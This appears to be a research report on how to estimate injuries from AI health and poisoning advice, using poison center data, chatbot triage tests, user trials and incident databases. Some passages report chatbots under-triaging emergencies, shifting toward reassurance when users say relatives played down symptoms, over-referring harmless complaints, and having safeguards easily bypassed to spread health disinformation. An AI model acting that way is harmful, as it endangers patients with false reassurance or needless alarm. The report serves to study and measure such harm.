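False flags usually push the odds ratio toward 1. In the earlier example of screening questions, only 26% of the flagged calls were correct. At that rate, 74% of the flagged records here would be ordinary cases, and cleaning mixtures would make up about 1% of those. For mixtures to make up 3% of all flagged records, they would have to make up about 8.5% of the genuine AI cases. The true odds ratio would then be close to 9, and the false flags would have reduced it to 2.9.

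Recording the order of events matters just as much. Suppose that the field showed only that someone had consulted an AI, and that another 1,000 people called after an AI frightened them about old food. The flagged records would now include 30 cleaning mixtures and 1,970 other exposures, and the ratio would fall to about 1.4:

(30 × 18,800) ÷ (1,970 × 200) ≈ 1.4

The same 30 people breathed in the fumes, but the needless calls hide half of the signal, so a surge like the one in France could make the dangerous advice harder to find.

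### How large an effect would be visible

In 2024 US poison centers recorded about 5,700 human exposures a day. Including requests for information and calls about animals, they handled 2,418,426 cases that year, or about 6,600 a day, according to America's Poison Centers. If AI answers caused ten additional poisonings a day and the centers heard about all of them, they would receive ten more cases a day, and 3,650 people would be injured over a year.

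Those ten extra cases would not be noticeable in any one day's count. A daily count of 5,700 has a standard deviation of about 75 from chance alone, and weekends, weather and school holidays add more variation. A full year of data would not help much, because the additional 3,650 cases would raise the annual total by 0.17%. The actual total rose by nearly 28,000 between 2022 and 2024, for reasons nobody can fully separate.

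As a rough rule, an increase is unlikely to be due to chance if it exceeds three standard deviations. The next table applies this rule to several series. The last two baselines are invented.

| Series | Usual count | Additional cases needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US human exposures in a day | 5,700 | about 230 | 4% |
| US major effects and deaths in a day | 104 | about 31 | 30% |
| US major effects and deaths in 30 days | 3,120 | about 170 | 5% |
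| One poison center's calls in a day | 100 | about 30 | 30% |
| A rare substance in a year | 3 | about 5 | 170% |

These figures are a best case because they account only for chance variation, but they still show the advantage of a narrower series. If all ten daily victims suffered major effects, there would be 300 more such cases in a month, well above the 170 needed. Most dosing errors are much milder, though, and would not stand out among other cases with minor effects.

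An increase is much easier to detect when the substance is rare. If the centers normally recorded three bromide poisonings a year and then recorded 13, chance alone would produce a count that high only about once in 60,000 years. Those ten additional cases would be enough to justify an investigation, even though ten additional cases a day would be too few to notice in the national total. The increase would appear in the records only if doctors recognized the bromide.

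Analysts who don't know which substance to look for also risk many false alarms. The US system has more than 1,100 generic codes. If analysts tested each code every year and investigated any increase that chance would produce one time in 20, they would get about 56 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold would remove most of these, but also some real signals. Testing AI answer engines could show which dangerous suggestions they make, and analysts could then closely watch the few substances involved.

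Mixtures of household cleaners are a promising middle case, because the fumes have their own code in the US system and few people make them on purpose. Anses is now reviewing French cases of people who breathed in chlorine after mixing products such as bleach and descaler at home. The results could serve as a baseline for later increases. There is no equivalent for common medicines. If chatbots led ten more parents a year to give their children twice the right dose of acetaminophen, the cases would be recorded among thousands of ordinary mistakes with the same drug, and no analysis of call numbers would reveal them.

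## Estimating harm from tests of AI answers and trials with users

Researchers can still estimate injuries that are too ordinary to show up in call numbers by starting from the other end. They measure how often AI answers are dangerous, then work forward to the number of people hurt:

net injuries = (N × w × a × i) − H

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Questions that people ask |
| w | Share of answers that are dangerously wrong |
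| a | Share of those answers that someone acts on |
| i | Share of the people who act that suffer an injury |
| H | Injuries that the same people would have suffered from other bad advice, or from none, without the AI |

This is a shorter form of the chain from question to record. Here a combines believing an answer with acting on it, and i combines exposure with injury. The last two links, contacting a service and mentioning a chatbot, are left out because the estimate doesn't depend on them. A mother who believed a reassuring answer and called nobody therefore counts as much as a patient in a hospital.

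### How often answers are dangerous

Most of the research concerns w. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) used 222 short questions of the kind search engines suggest, such as what to do if a child swallows a penny. Between September and December 2024, the researchers typed each question into the public websites of four chatbots, which produced 888 answers. Physicians who did not know which chatbot had written an answer marked it unsafe if acting on any part of it could harm a patient.

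The share of unsafe answers was 5.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 13.1% for Llama and 13.5% for GPT-4o. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures don't describe current models. They are also imprecise. Claude's 5.0% is 11 of 222 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8% to 8.7%, and only one physician judged each answer.

The errors also differed greatly in how much harm they could do. Several answers recommended water for babies, which can kill a young infant. A physician faulted GPT-4o's advice on the swallowed penny because it did not check that the object wasn't a button battery. That error would matter only for the few families who had mistaken a battery for a penny. All four chatbots gave a problematic answer to a basic first-aid question about how to treat hypothermia.

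Draelos and colleagues calculate that if people ask chatbots 43 million medical questions a month and 5% of the answers are unsafe, chatbots would give more than 2 million unsafe answers a month. This figure is the number of questions (N) multiplied by the rate of unsafe answers (w), and it doesn't account for whether anyone acts on those answers.

Some tests use questions that make w look higher than it would be in ordinary use. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports on an audit in which two experts rated five chatbots' answers to 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They judged 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. But the researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions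 “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Such a test is useful for finding weaknesses, but 19.6% would be a poor value for w unless most users asked loaded questions.

There seems to be little evidence on the chatbots people were using in the autumn of 2026. In October, Illingworth informally put five of the most common health questions to four of them and concluded that the main problem had become what they leave out. Omissions are harder to grade than false statements, because the grader has to know what is missing. They matter a great deal for poisoning. A poison specialist would ask for the child's weight and the product's strength, and a chatbot that gives a dose without asking may be right for one child and dangerously wrong for another. Draelos and colleagues also found that the most common fault was failing to ask for such details.

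### Whether answers send people to the right place

Other tests grade the level of care that an answer recommends. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the case needs, which is a form of false reassurance. Over-triage means recommending more urgent care than the case needs, which leads to over-referral.

In the best-known test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with measurements such as blood results and one without. They entered each of the 60 versions into ChatGPT Health 16 times, changing details such as the patient's race and sex, and collected 960 answers between January 9 and 11, 2026. Each time, it had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now).

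News reports focused on the finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. This figure comes from 64 answers about only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, and it got them all right.

| Emergency | Under-triaged answers |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 32 |
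| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 128 |

Combining all six emergencies gives 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage can be used as w for real emergencies, because both depend on which conditions the researchers included. None of the scenarios was a poisoning, but many poisonings probably resemble the asthma and diabetes cases more than the stroke, since a person can look well for hours before becoming seriously ill.

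The test also found that when the right answer was to stay at home, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor or going to a hospital 65% of the time. This rose to 95% when it was given no measurements, which a parent asking about a swallowed product rarely has.

Other people's comments could also change the advice. In borderline cases in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers when the prompt said that family or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Most of these shifts were toward less urgent care. A mother who types that her husband thinks two tablets won't hurt their son might therefore get a more reassuring answer than if she described only the tablets.

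OpenAI welcomed independent research but told Pulse, a British medical magazine, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. The objection about typical use has some support, because the prompt required ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information in the message and to pick a lettered answer even if it would normally ask a question first.

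Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much such rules matter. They gave the same 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the wording of the cases and the form of the answer. The table shows the results for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
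|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

With the same models and the same medical facts, the measured rate of under-triage varied threefold. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage had told the patient to get care the same day. The scoring system had no letter for same-day care, so the graders recorded these answers as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers did not agree that the asthma case required an emergency room. The models may also have given different advice in different formats, and the study could not fully separate this from the effect of scoring.

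About 60% of the free-text answers were conditional, for example telling the patient to go to the emergency room if a blood sugar reading was high. A test that stops after one answer can't show what would happen when the patient replied. *CARE-Bench* (2026), another triage test, sometimes counts a short question back to the user as the best response to a vague message such as "I feel dizzy". For some poisonings, though, a conditional answer could be dangerous, because a parent advised to go to a hospital only if the child becomes drowsy may wait past the hours when treatment would work best.

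In more ordinary cases, the most common error is too much caution. Bionity's *ChatGPT advises going to the doctor too often for harmless complaints* (2026) reports that researchers at the Technical University of Berlin gave 22 versions of ChatGPT the real complaints of 45 patients, ten times each. The best version was right 74% of the time, and accuracy had improved only slightly since GPT-4. In 70% of all errors, the patient could safely have stayed at home. Such errors are consistent with the rise in needless calls in France, although that rise followed the launch of a Google product and the researchers tested only ChatGPT.

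The Berlin team also found that in 42% of cases, GPT-5 gave both right and wrong answers to identical input. The team chose cases that resembled everyday complaints, so few were true emergencies. The study therefore provides useful evidence about over-referral but little about missed emergencies.

### Tests on first aid and poisoning

Tests closer to poisoning have been small or aimed at professionals. West, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five first-aid emergencies, including an opioid overdose and frostbite, three times each. Both models always recognized the problem and recommended the right level of care. Claude's first-aid advice scored the full 2 points, while GPT-4o's averaged 1.5. But each model gave only 15 answers, and 15 safe answers in a row would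 not rule out that nearly 20% of a model's answers are dangerous.

*Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures* (Brown, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 25 difficult toxicology cases. The models named the right diagnosis in 88% to 96% of cases. These are high scores, but a case written for toxicologists already contains the relevant facts, and a parent with a half-empty bottle may not know which facts are relevant. The researchers also noticed that one model sometimes gave specific drug doses or antidote details that needed careful checking. The study was not designed to measure how often AI gives a member of the public a wrong dose or a dangerous cleaning recipe.

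A study of two online tools suggests how to estimate harm from tests of AI answers. In *How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree*, Chary, Reid and Litovitz entered the details of 800 real poison center cases into webPOISONCONTROL and a simpler tool, PoisonHelp, then compared the tools' recommendations with what the center's specialists had advised.

| Recommendation | Poison center | webPOISONCONTROL | PoisonHelp |
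|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 740 (93%) | 499 (62%) | 138 (17%) |
| Go to an emergency room | 60 (7%) | 14 (2%) | 0 |
| Call a poison center | 0 | 287 (36%) | 662 (83%) |

The method would work for an AI answer engine, though neither tool is one. The most important cases are the 60 people whom the specialists sent to an emergency room. WebPOISONCONTROL told three of them to stay at home. The researchers reviewed these three cases and decided that the specialists had been too cautious in two, and that the third person had needed only a non-urgent psychiatric evaluation. Without this review, the tool's advice in all three cases would have looked like dangerous errors.

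Sixty cases are too few to show that a tool is safe, because even if it makes no dangerous errors in 60 serious cases, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 5%. A larger study should include many more serious cases than a random sample would contain. Chary and colleagues left out self-harm, pregnancy and exposures to several substances, so a case like Sam Nelson's would not have qualified. The cases came from one center, and the study's contact address belongs to the organization that runs webPOISONCONTROL.

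Toxicologists typed in the details instead of members of the public. This would matter even more for a chatbot, because most of the difficulty may be in what people choose to tell it. A better version would give volunteers the facts that each caller had at the time, let them ask a chatbot in their own words, and have specialists judge the whole conversation without knowing which product it came from. The poison center's records would show what happened to many of the real patients, so researchers could separate harmless disagreements from dangerous ones.

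### What happened when people used the chatbots themselves

The largest study of the public using chatbots for medical decisions shows that much can go wrong when people use even a good model to make a decision. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which people read a scenario written by doctors, then said what might be wrong and where to seek care. One scenario was about a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another about a new mother who was always exhausted and out of breath.

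The trial had 1,298 participants. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they liked, such as a web search or their own judgment. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified the right condition 94.9% of the time, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026). People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group.

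The models failed in about 5% of scenarios on their own and in more than 65% when a person used them. Participants often didn't know what information to give the model. Small changes in wording led to very different answers, and many replies mixed good advice with bad. Often a model mentioned the right condition but the participant left it out of the final answer.

An estimate that uses w from test questions could therefore be far too low. The failure rates can't directly replace w, because someone can fail to name a condition and still go to the right place for care. But a parent who types the wrong strength of a medicine into a chatbot may get a dose that is correct for that strength but dangerous with the medicine they have. A grader who sees only the conversation would mark that answer as safe.

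The control group is just as valuable, because it provides information about H. If the researchers had tested only people with chatbots, the low scores would have looked like harm done by AI. But on average, these people's decisions were about as good as those of people without chatbots. The chatbots could still have misled some people and helped others, with the effects cancelling out in the average. Since nobody in the trial was ill, the trial provides no information about injuries.

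OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the trial had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since fixed some of the problems. Newer models may well get more information from users. In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of the free-text answers included at least one direct question to the patient. Only a new trial with real users could show whether this has narrowed the gap.

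### How many people act on an answer

Surveys provide some evidence on a. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that 14% of people who had recently used AI for health skipped seeing a provider because of what the AI told them. It projects this to about 14 million US adults, although 14% of the 66 million users it counts would be about 9 million. Many of these people may have been right not to see a provider. In the same survey, 19% of users said that AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures.

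Young adults are the least likely to have a clinician check AI health advice. KFF found that 21% of adults under 30 had used AI for physical health advice in the past year and not followed up with a doctor, about twice the share among older adults. In a British poll of more than 2,000 people, about one in seven said they used chatbots for health advice instead of seeing their family doctor (Health Tech World, *‘Highly concerning’ poll reveals one in seven preferring AI*, 2026).

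These surveys measure how often people act on AI answers in general, but the formula requires the share who act on dangerously wrong ones, which could be very different. A bizarre error may make people distrust the advice, while a dose that is wrong by a factor of two looks as plausible as the right one. In the West Health survey, 11% of recent users said that AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. Users noticed these errors, so they were probably least likely to follow them.

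In a survey that asked directly about injury, Canadians who had followed AI health advice were five times as likely as those who hadn't to report a bad effect on their health, according to CP24's *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* (2026). This figure can't be used as it is, because people who are already ill have more reason to seek advice and more bad effects to report, and nobody checked whether the advice had caused them.

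### Working through an estimate

Suppose that people ask an AI answer engine 1,000,000 questions about medicines, first aid and chemicals. If 5% of the answers are dangerously wrong, people act on 20% of those, and 1% of the people who act are injured, then

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 100 injuries

The 5% matches the result for the safest chatbot in the 2024 test. The other two shares are guesses. If each of the three shares could be three times higher or lower, the estimate could range from a handful of injuries to thousands.

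| | Dangerously wrong | Acted on | Injured | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three lower | 1.7% | 6.7% | 0.33% | 4 |
| Middle | 5% | 20% | 1% | 100 |
| All three higher | 15% | 60% | 3% | 2,700 |

All three guesses are unlikely to be wrong by that much in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and a threefold error either way covers 95% of the possibilities for each share, the uncertainties combine like this:

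combined factor = e^√((ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 6.7

The range is then 100 ÷ 6.7 to 100 × 6.7, or about 15 to 670 injuries. This is narrower than 4 to 2,700 but still too wide to show whether the problem is rare or common.

The least certain share is i, the proportion of people acting on a dangerous answer who are injured. A threefold range for i is probably too narrow, because dangerous answers range from double doses that do no harm to mixtures that fill a bathroom with chlorine gas. If i could be ten times higher or lower, the range for the overall estimate widens to between 6 and 1,600. The next table shows how much measuring one share perfectly would then narrow that range.

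| Share measured perfectly | Range of injuries |
|---|---|
| None | 6 to 1,600 |
| Dangerously wrong (w) | 8 to 1,300 |
| Acted on (a) | 8 to 1,300 |
| Injured (i) | 21 to 470 |

Grading more answers, which is what most researchers do, would therefore hardly improve the estimate. Measuring i requires following up real users who acted on dangerous answers. If researchers followed 1,000 such people and ten were injured, they would estimate i at 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At the rates assumed here, they would have to screen about 100,000 conversations to find those 1,000 people. They would also have to warn anyone still in danger, which would change the injury rate they were trying to measure.

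For medicines, poison center records offer a partial substitute. Specialists know roughly what happens to children who swallow a given amount of acetaminophen, so a researcher could convert each wrong dose in a test into a likely outcome. Giving the three-year-old 10 mL instead of 5 would add almost nothing to the total estimated harm, but giving a child ten times the right dose could add much more.

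A trial could safely measure how often parents follow wrong advice about doses. Parents would ask a chatbot how much medicine to give an imaginary child, then draw that amount of colored water into a syringe. The researchers would secretly replace some of the answers with wrong ones, count how many parents followed them, and explain the deception afterward. Parents caring for a sick child at night might be less careful than these volunteers, or they might be more careful because they are frightened.

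Multiplying averages can also mislead when the shares are related. Suppose the 50,000 dangerous answers consist of 45,000 subtle errors, which would injure 0.2% of the people who followed them, and 5,000 gross errors, which would injure 8.2%. The average across all the answers is 1%. But if people follow 22% of the subtle errors and only 2% of the gross ones, they still act on 20% of the dangerous answers overall, and the number of injuries is

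(45,000 × 0.22 × 0.002) + (5,000 × 0.02 × 0.082) ≈ 20 + 8 = 28

The simple formula gives 100 because it assumes that people are as likely to follow an absurd answer as a plausible one. If the most convincing errors were also the most harmful, the formula would give too low a number. Researchers should therefore estimate the harm from each kind of error separately and add the results.

H has not been subtracted from any of these figures. If H were above 100, AI answers would on balance have prevented injuries, and both numbers are too uncertain to rule this out. A trial with a control group is better because it measures the difference directly instead of subtracting one guess from another.

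The same method can estimate unnecessary calls. If 5% of a million answers needlessly sent people to a poison center, and 20% of those people called, the centers would receive 10,000 extra calls, almost as many as the exposures US centers record in two days.

### Rates, comparisons and limits

Unlike a collection of case reports, the formula has a denominator, so its result can be compared with the injury rate for another source of advice. The middle estimate is 100 injuries per million questions, or one in 10,000. Outsiders can't yet turn this rate into a national total because they don't know N. If one in 1,000 of the 40 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT each day asked about a dose, a burn or a chemical, they would ask 40,000 such questions a day. At the middle estimate, four injuries a day would result, too few to notice in poison center totals.

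Comparisons between products are more reliable than totals because some of the unknown shares cancel out. If users of two chatbots are equally likely to act on a dangerous answer and to be hurt by it, the ratio of injuries per question equals the ratio of the two values of w. In the 2024 test, that ratio was 13.5 ÷ 5.0, so GPT-4o would have caused about 2.7 times as many injuries per question as Claude, whatever the true numbers were. The comparison fails if one product's errors are more severe or more persuasive than the other's.

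Tests can also reveal dangerous answers before anyone is hurt. A poison center learns about a dangerous cleaning recipe only after someone has tried it, but a tester can ask a new model the same few hundred questions on the day it is released. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* recommends checking behavior as well as facts, including whether a model asks key questions first and corrects a user's unsafe plan. For poisonings, testers could check whether the model asks for a child's weight, or objects when a parent proposes to make the child vomit.

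But the result is calculated from shares, not counted from identified injuries. The formula would give 100 even if nobody had been hurt, and no investigator could look up the hundred people to check. Recorded cases can still rule out some estimates. Suppose a test implied 2,700 chlorine injuries a year from AI cleaning advice, but poison centers and hospitals together, after allowing for unreported cases, could account for only 900 from all causes. Then at least one of the shares in the formula must be too high.

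## Incident databases, company logs and duties to report

Public databases of AI incidents record some cases, mostly from news reports. AI companies hold much better evidence in their conversation logs, but few laws require them to share any of it.

### How two databases find their cases

The AI Incident Database is a public archive. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors review it. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). The number of incidents is smaller because several reports can describe the same incident. For example, the entry on Sam Nelson's death has three reports, including the New York Post's *California teen dies of overdose after months seeking drug advice from ChatGPT* (2026).

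Before creating an entry, editors of the AI Incident Database ask whether there was a specific event, an identifiable AI system, actual or near harm, and adequate evidence. They also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI (Atherton and McGregor, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, 2026). This last question is close to the test for attributable harm, but the editors have to answer it from public documents, and the database doesn't independently verify every allegation.

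Under these rules, a wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't count as an incident. If a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose and a pharmacist happened to stop a parent from giving it, the event could count as near harm. The guide excludes ordinary inconvenience, so a needless call to a poison center would probably not qualify, and the database leaves out most over-referral.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that relies on software instead of editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

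1. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups those about the same event and passes on the events that involve AI.
2. A small language model filters out events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest. An "incident" is an event in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and a "hazard" is one in which it plausibly could.
3. The models label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
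4. Another model adds details such as the type of harm and checks whether the event matches an existing entry.

The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A death that is reported in January and leads to a lawsuit in May could therefore be counted twice. The number of new entries is also unclear, because the OECD's description gives an average of about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

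### A laboratory study in the injury data

The OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail, Enabling Spread of Health Disinformation*. It describes an experiment in which researchers instructed several leading chatbots to give false health information and found that the safeguards were easy to get around. The monitor labels this an incident and lists the type of harm as physical injury, although the entry doesn't identify anyone who believed one of the answers or fell ill.

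The label came from a fairly close vote. The software labeled nine of the entry's 15 articles as describing an incident and six as describing a hazard. Several outlets ran a Reuters story under the same headline, and the software labeled it an incident at Reuters and CNA but a hazard at BusinessWorld. If the software had labeled two of the nine articles as hazards instead, the entry would have become a hazard.

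A similar OECD entry, *Study Finds AI Chatbots Frequently Give Inaccurate Medical Advice*, did become one. It covers a Penn State study in which chatbots answered everyday health questions with about 76% accuracy. Nobody was hurt in either study, but a researcher counting incidents that involved physical injury would include the first and leave out the second. The AI Incident Database would normally file such a study as an "issue", its category for harm that has not yet happened.

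### Why the totals are not rates

A count of incidents can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because more people report what happens. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these causes by examining how often a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in US conversations about the subject.

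| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases among those entries | 1 | 3 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The OECD entries rose almost tenfold, but most were duplicates or general stories about the problem. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose by a factor of only 1.7. Because use grew faster, the share of conversations with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%. Each conversation had probably become safer, but someone who saw only the entries would have concluded that chatbots were becoming far more dangerous.

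These estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and assumed that other chatbots had a similar rate. Their model gives a probability of only 59% that use rose while the risk per conversation fell.

Researchers at the OECD have tried another correction, dividing the number of incidents by the number of AI-related news events. Incidents are increasing, but their share of AI news is stable. This correction accounts for growing press interest in AI, but not for how many people asked AI about a dose. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies models designed for disease outbreaks, including corrections for late reports. It still describes its results as patterns in reporting, not true incident rates.

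The databases are still useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for. A tester can turn an entry into a question for each new model, and a poison center can watch for the substance involved. Once someone has removed the duplicates and checked the facts, the remaining cases set a minimum for the true total. For bad advice about medicines and chemicals, that minimum is probably far too low, because ordinary mistakes, such as a parent getting a dose wrong, rarely make the news.

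### What companies know and poison centers don't

AI companies and poison centers each hold about half of the evidence needed to count injuries.

| Fact | Poison center | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | Only if the caller reads them out | Yes |
| Model version and time of the answer | Rarely | Yes |
| Number of similar questions | No | Yes |
| Substance and amount taken | Usually | Only if the user typed them |
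| What the person did next | Often | Only if the user came back |
| Symptoms and outcome | Often | Rarely |

To calculate a rate of injuries, researchers need to know how many similar questions users asked. OpenAI's figure on suicidal planning shows that a company can count one type of conversation and publish the result without identifying anyone. No company appears to have done this for questions about doses, burns or swallowed chemicals.

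If a poison center told a company that its model had given a caller a dangerous recipe, the company could also search for every conversation in which the same model version gave similar advice and warn those users, which a poison center cannot do.

According to Reiter, usage data and feedback currently go only to the companies, which treat them as commercially sensitive. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would generally limit companies to keeping chat logs for two years, as Giella reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (2026). That would be long enough for a follow-up study, but a researcher comparing answers from 2026 with answers from 2029 would need the company to have saved anonymous counts before deleting the conversations.

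### A follow-up study, step by step

A company and an independent research team could combine the two halves of the evidence. Nobody appears to have published such a study for poisonings, but every step would use an established method.

1. The company's software finds conversations about exposures and draws a random sample, with extra conversations from those that look dangerous.
2. Two toxicologists independently grade each conversation, without knowing which product it came from or what happened to the user.
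3. The company sends every user in the sample the same neutral message, three days after the conversation and again after a month.
4. Users who agree to take part say whether an exposure happened, whether it came before or after the answer, what they did, and whether anyone fell ill.
5. The researchers link consenting users to hospital, poison center and death records.
6. They compare injuries among people who received dangerous answers with injuries among people who received safe answers to similar questions.

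The first step needs extra dangerous-looking conversations because a purely random sample would contain few bad answers. The researchers then have to weight the results. Suppose the company has a million conversations about exposures and its software flags 20,000 as risky. The toxicologists grade 2,000 of the flagged conversations and 2,000 of the other 980,000. Each flagged conversation in the sample stands for 10, and each of the others stands for 490. If the toxicologists find 600 dangerous answers in the first group and 10 in the second, the estimated total is

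(600 × 10) + (10 × 490) = 6,000 + 4,900 = 10,900

Almost half of the estimate comes from ten conversations that the software missed. Their contribution could range from about 2,400 to 9,000 through chance alone, so grading more unflagged conversations would improve the estimate more than grading more flagged ones.

The timing of the messages depends on the substance. Chlorine gas hurts people within minutes, while liver damage from acetaminophen can take two or three days to become obvious. The man who ate sodium bromide had been eating it for three months before he reached a hospital, so even the second message might have come too soon for him. The wording matters too, because other people may see the phone. A message such as "You recently asked a health question. How did things turn out?" reveals less than one that mentions an overdose.

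The research team can't wait three days to help someone in danger. Software would have to check new conversations immediately and send urgent warnings, and the researchers would have to analyze the warned users separately.

A university or public agency could link the data so that the company wouldn't see medical records and hospitals wouldn't see conversations. The company would send it names, dates of birth and the toxicologists' grades, and hospitals would send it diagnoses. Consent is simple when users ask about themselves. A parent can usually consent for a young child, but someone who asked about an elderly father would need his permission.

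The comparison in the last step shows how much harm dangerous answers do relative to safe ones, but not what would have happened without any AI answer. A search company could find that out by randomly assigning users who ask about medicines to see either AI summaries or ordinary search results. Companies often test new features this way, but they would also need to measure health outcomes.

### Who would not reply

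A survey sent to users would miss those who died and probably those in intensive care. It would have missed Sam Nelson, whose conversations were among the most dangerous a toxicologist could have graded. To include deaths, researchers would need users' permission in advance to search death records, perhaps when users first turned on a health feature. Otherwise, an ethics committee would have to approve a search without users' consent.

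Other groups would be missing for less obvious reasons. The company can't contact someone who read an AI summary without signing in. Some people delete embarrassing conversations, and others stop using a product after it has hurt them. A mother who still believes a reassuring answer may reply that everything is fine, and only her son's later hospital record would show otherwise.

Health records can help with this problem because they don't depend on patients replying. Reiter describes a study by Olsen and colleagues that searched the notes of a Danish psychiatric service, covering a population of 1.5 million people, for mentions of chatbots between September 2022 and June 2025. It found 38 cases in which chatbot use had caused harm, for example by strengthening a delusion. These cases were less than 0.1% of the service's patients, although clinicians don't record all chatbot use in their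 notes.

Researchers can also monitor conversations live. In a trial by Brodeur and colleagues, which Reiter also describes, 100 real patients used a Google chatbot before a medical appointment while physicians watched the conversations. The physicians never had to stop a session, though in three cases they added safety information or corrected a minor error. These results are reassuring about supervised use, but 100 people are far too few to reveal a rare injury.

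### What no injuries among 3,000 people would mean

The rule of three gives a quick limit on what a study with no injuries can rule out. If nobody among n people was injured, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The rule comes from asking how high the risk p could be before a result of zero became unlikely, meaning a chance of less than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

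n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If researchers followed 3,000 people and found no injuries, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. If 40,000 people asked about exposures every day, that rate would mean 40 injuries a day.

The middle estimate in the earlier worked example was one injury per 10,000 questions. At that rate, if each person asked one question, the expected number of injuries in a study of 3,000 people would be 0.3, and the chance of finding none would be 74%. A study would need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

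The rule also assumes that injured people are as likely to reply as everyone else. Suppose researchers invite 5,000 users, ten of whom were injured, and 3,000 reply. If each injured person has only a 10% chance of replying, there is a 35% chance that none of them will. The rule would then give an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, although the true rate was 1 in 500. Researchers who find no injuries therefore need to report their response rate, and preferably also the results of a search of death and hospital records for everyone they invited.

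### Follow-up and reporting systems for other products

The online tool webPOISONCONTROL already follows up with some users automatically. In a 2016 study of 9,256 cases, Litovitz and colleagues reported that the tool had advised 73.3% of users to stay at home and that automated follow-up had reached 31.2% of these. None of the roughly 2,100 people reached reported a major effect or a death. By the rule of three, the rate of such outcomes could still have been as high as about 1 in 700, and the outcomes of the other two-thirds of the home cases are unknown.

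Vaccine programs have done this on a much larger scale. When Covid-19 vaccination began, the CDC invited people to join v-safe, which texted them links to short health surveys. The surveys came daily for the first week and less often after that, and staff called people who reported needing medical care. More than 10 million people joined. They volunteered, so they were not a random sample, but they could report a problem without suspecting that the vaccine had caused it.

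US manufacturers of drugs, medical devices and many consumer products also have legal duties to report. The table shows what triggers a report or follow-up in each system, and what might trigger one for an AI answer engine.

| System | What sets it off | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| webPOISONCONTROL follow-up | A user completes a case and leaves contact details | A user asks about an exposure |
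| Vaccine text messages | A person receives a dose and enrolls | A user in a random sample receives dosing advice |
| Drug reports | The company learns of a serious side effect that is not on the label (15 days) | The company learns of a death or hospital stay after someone followed an answer |
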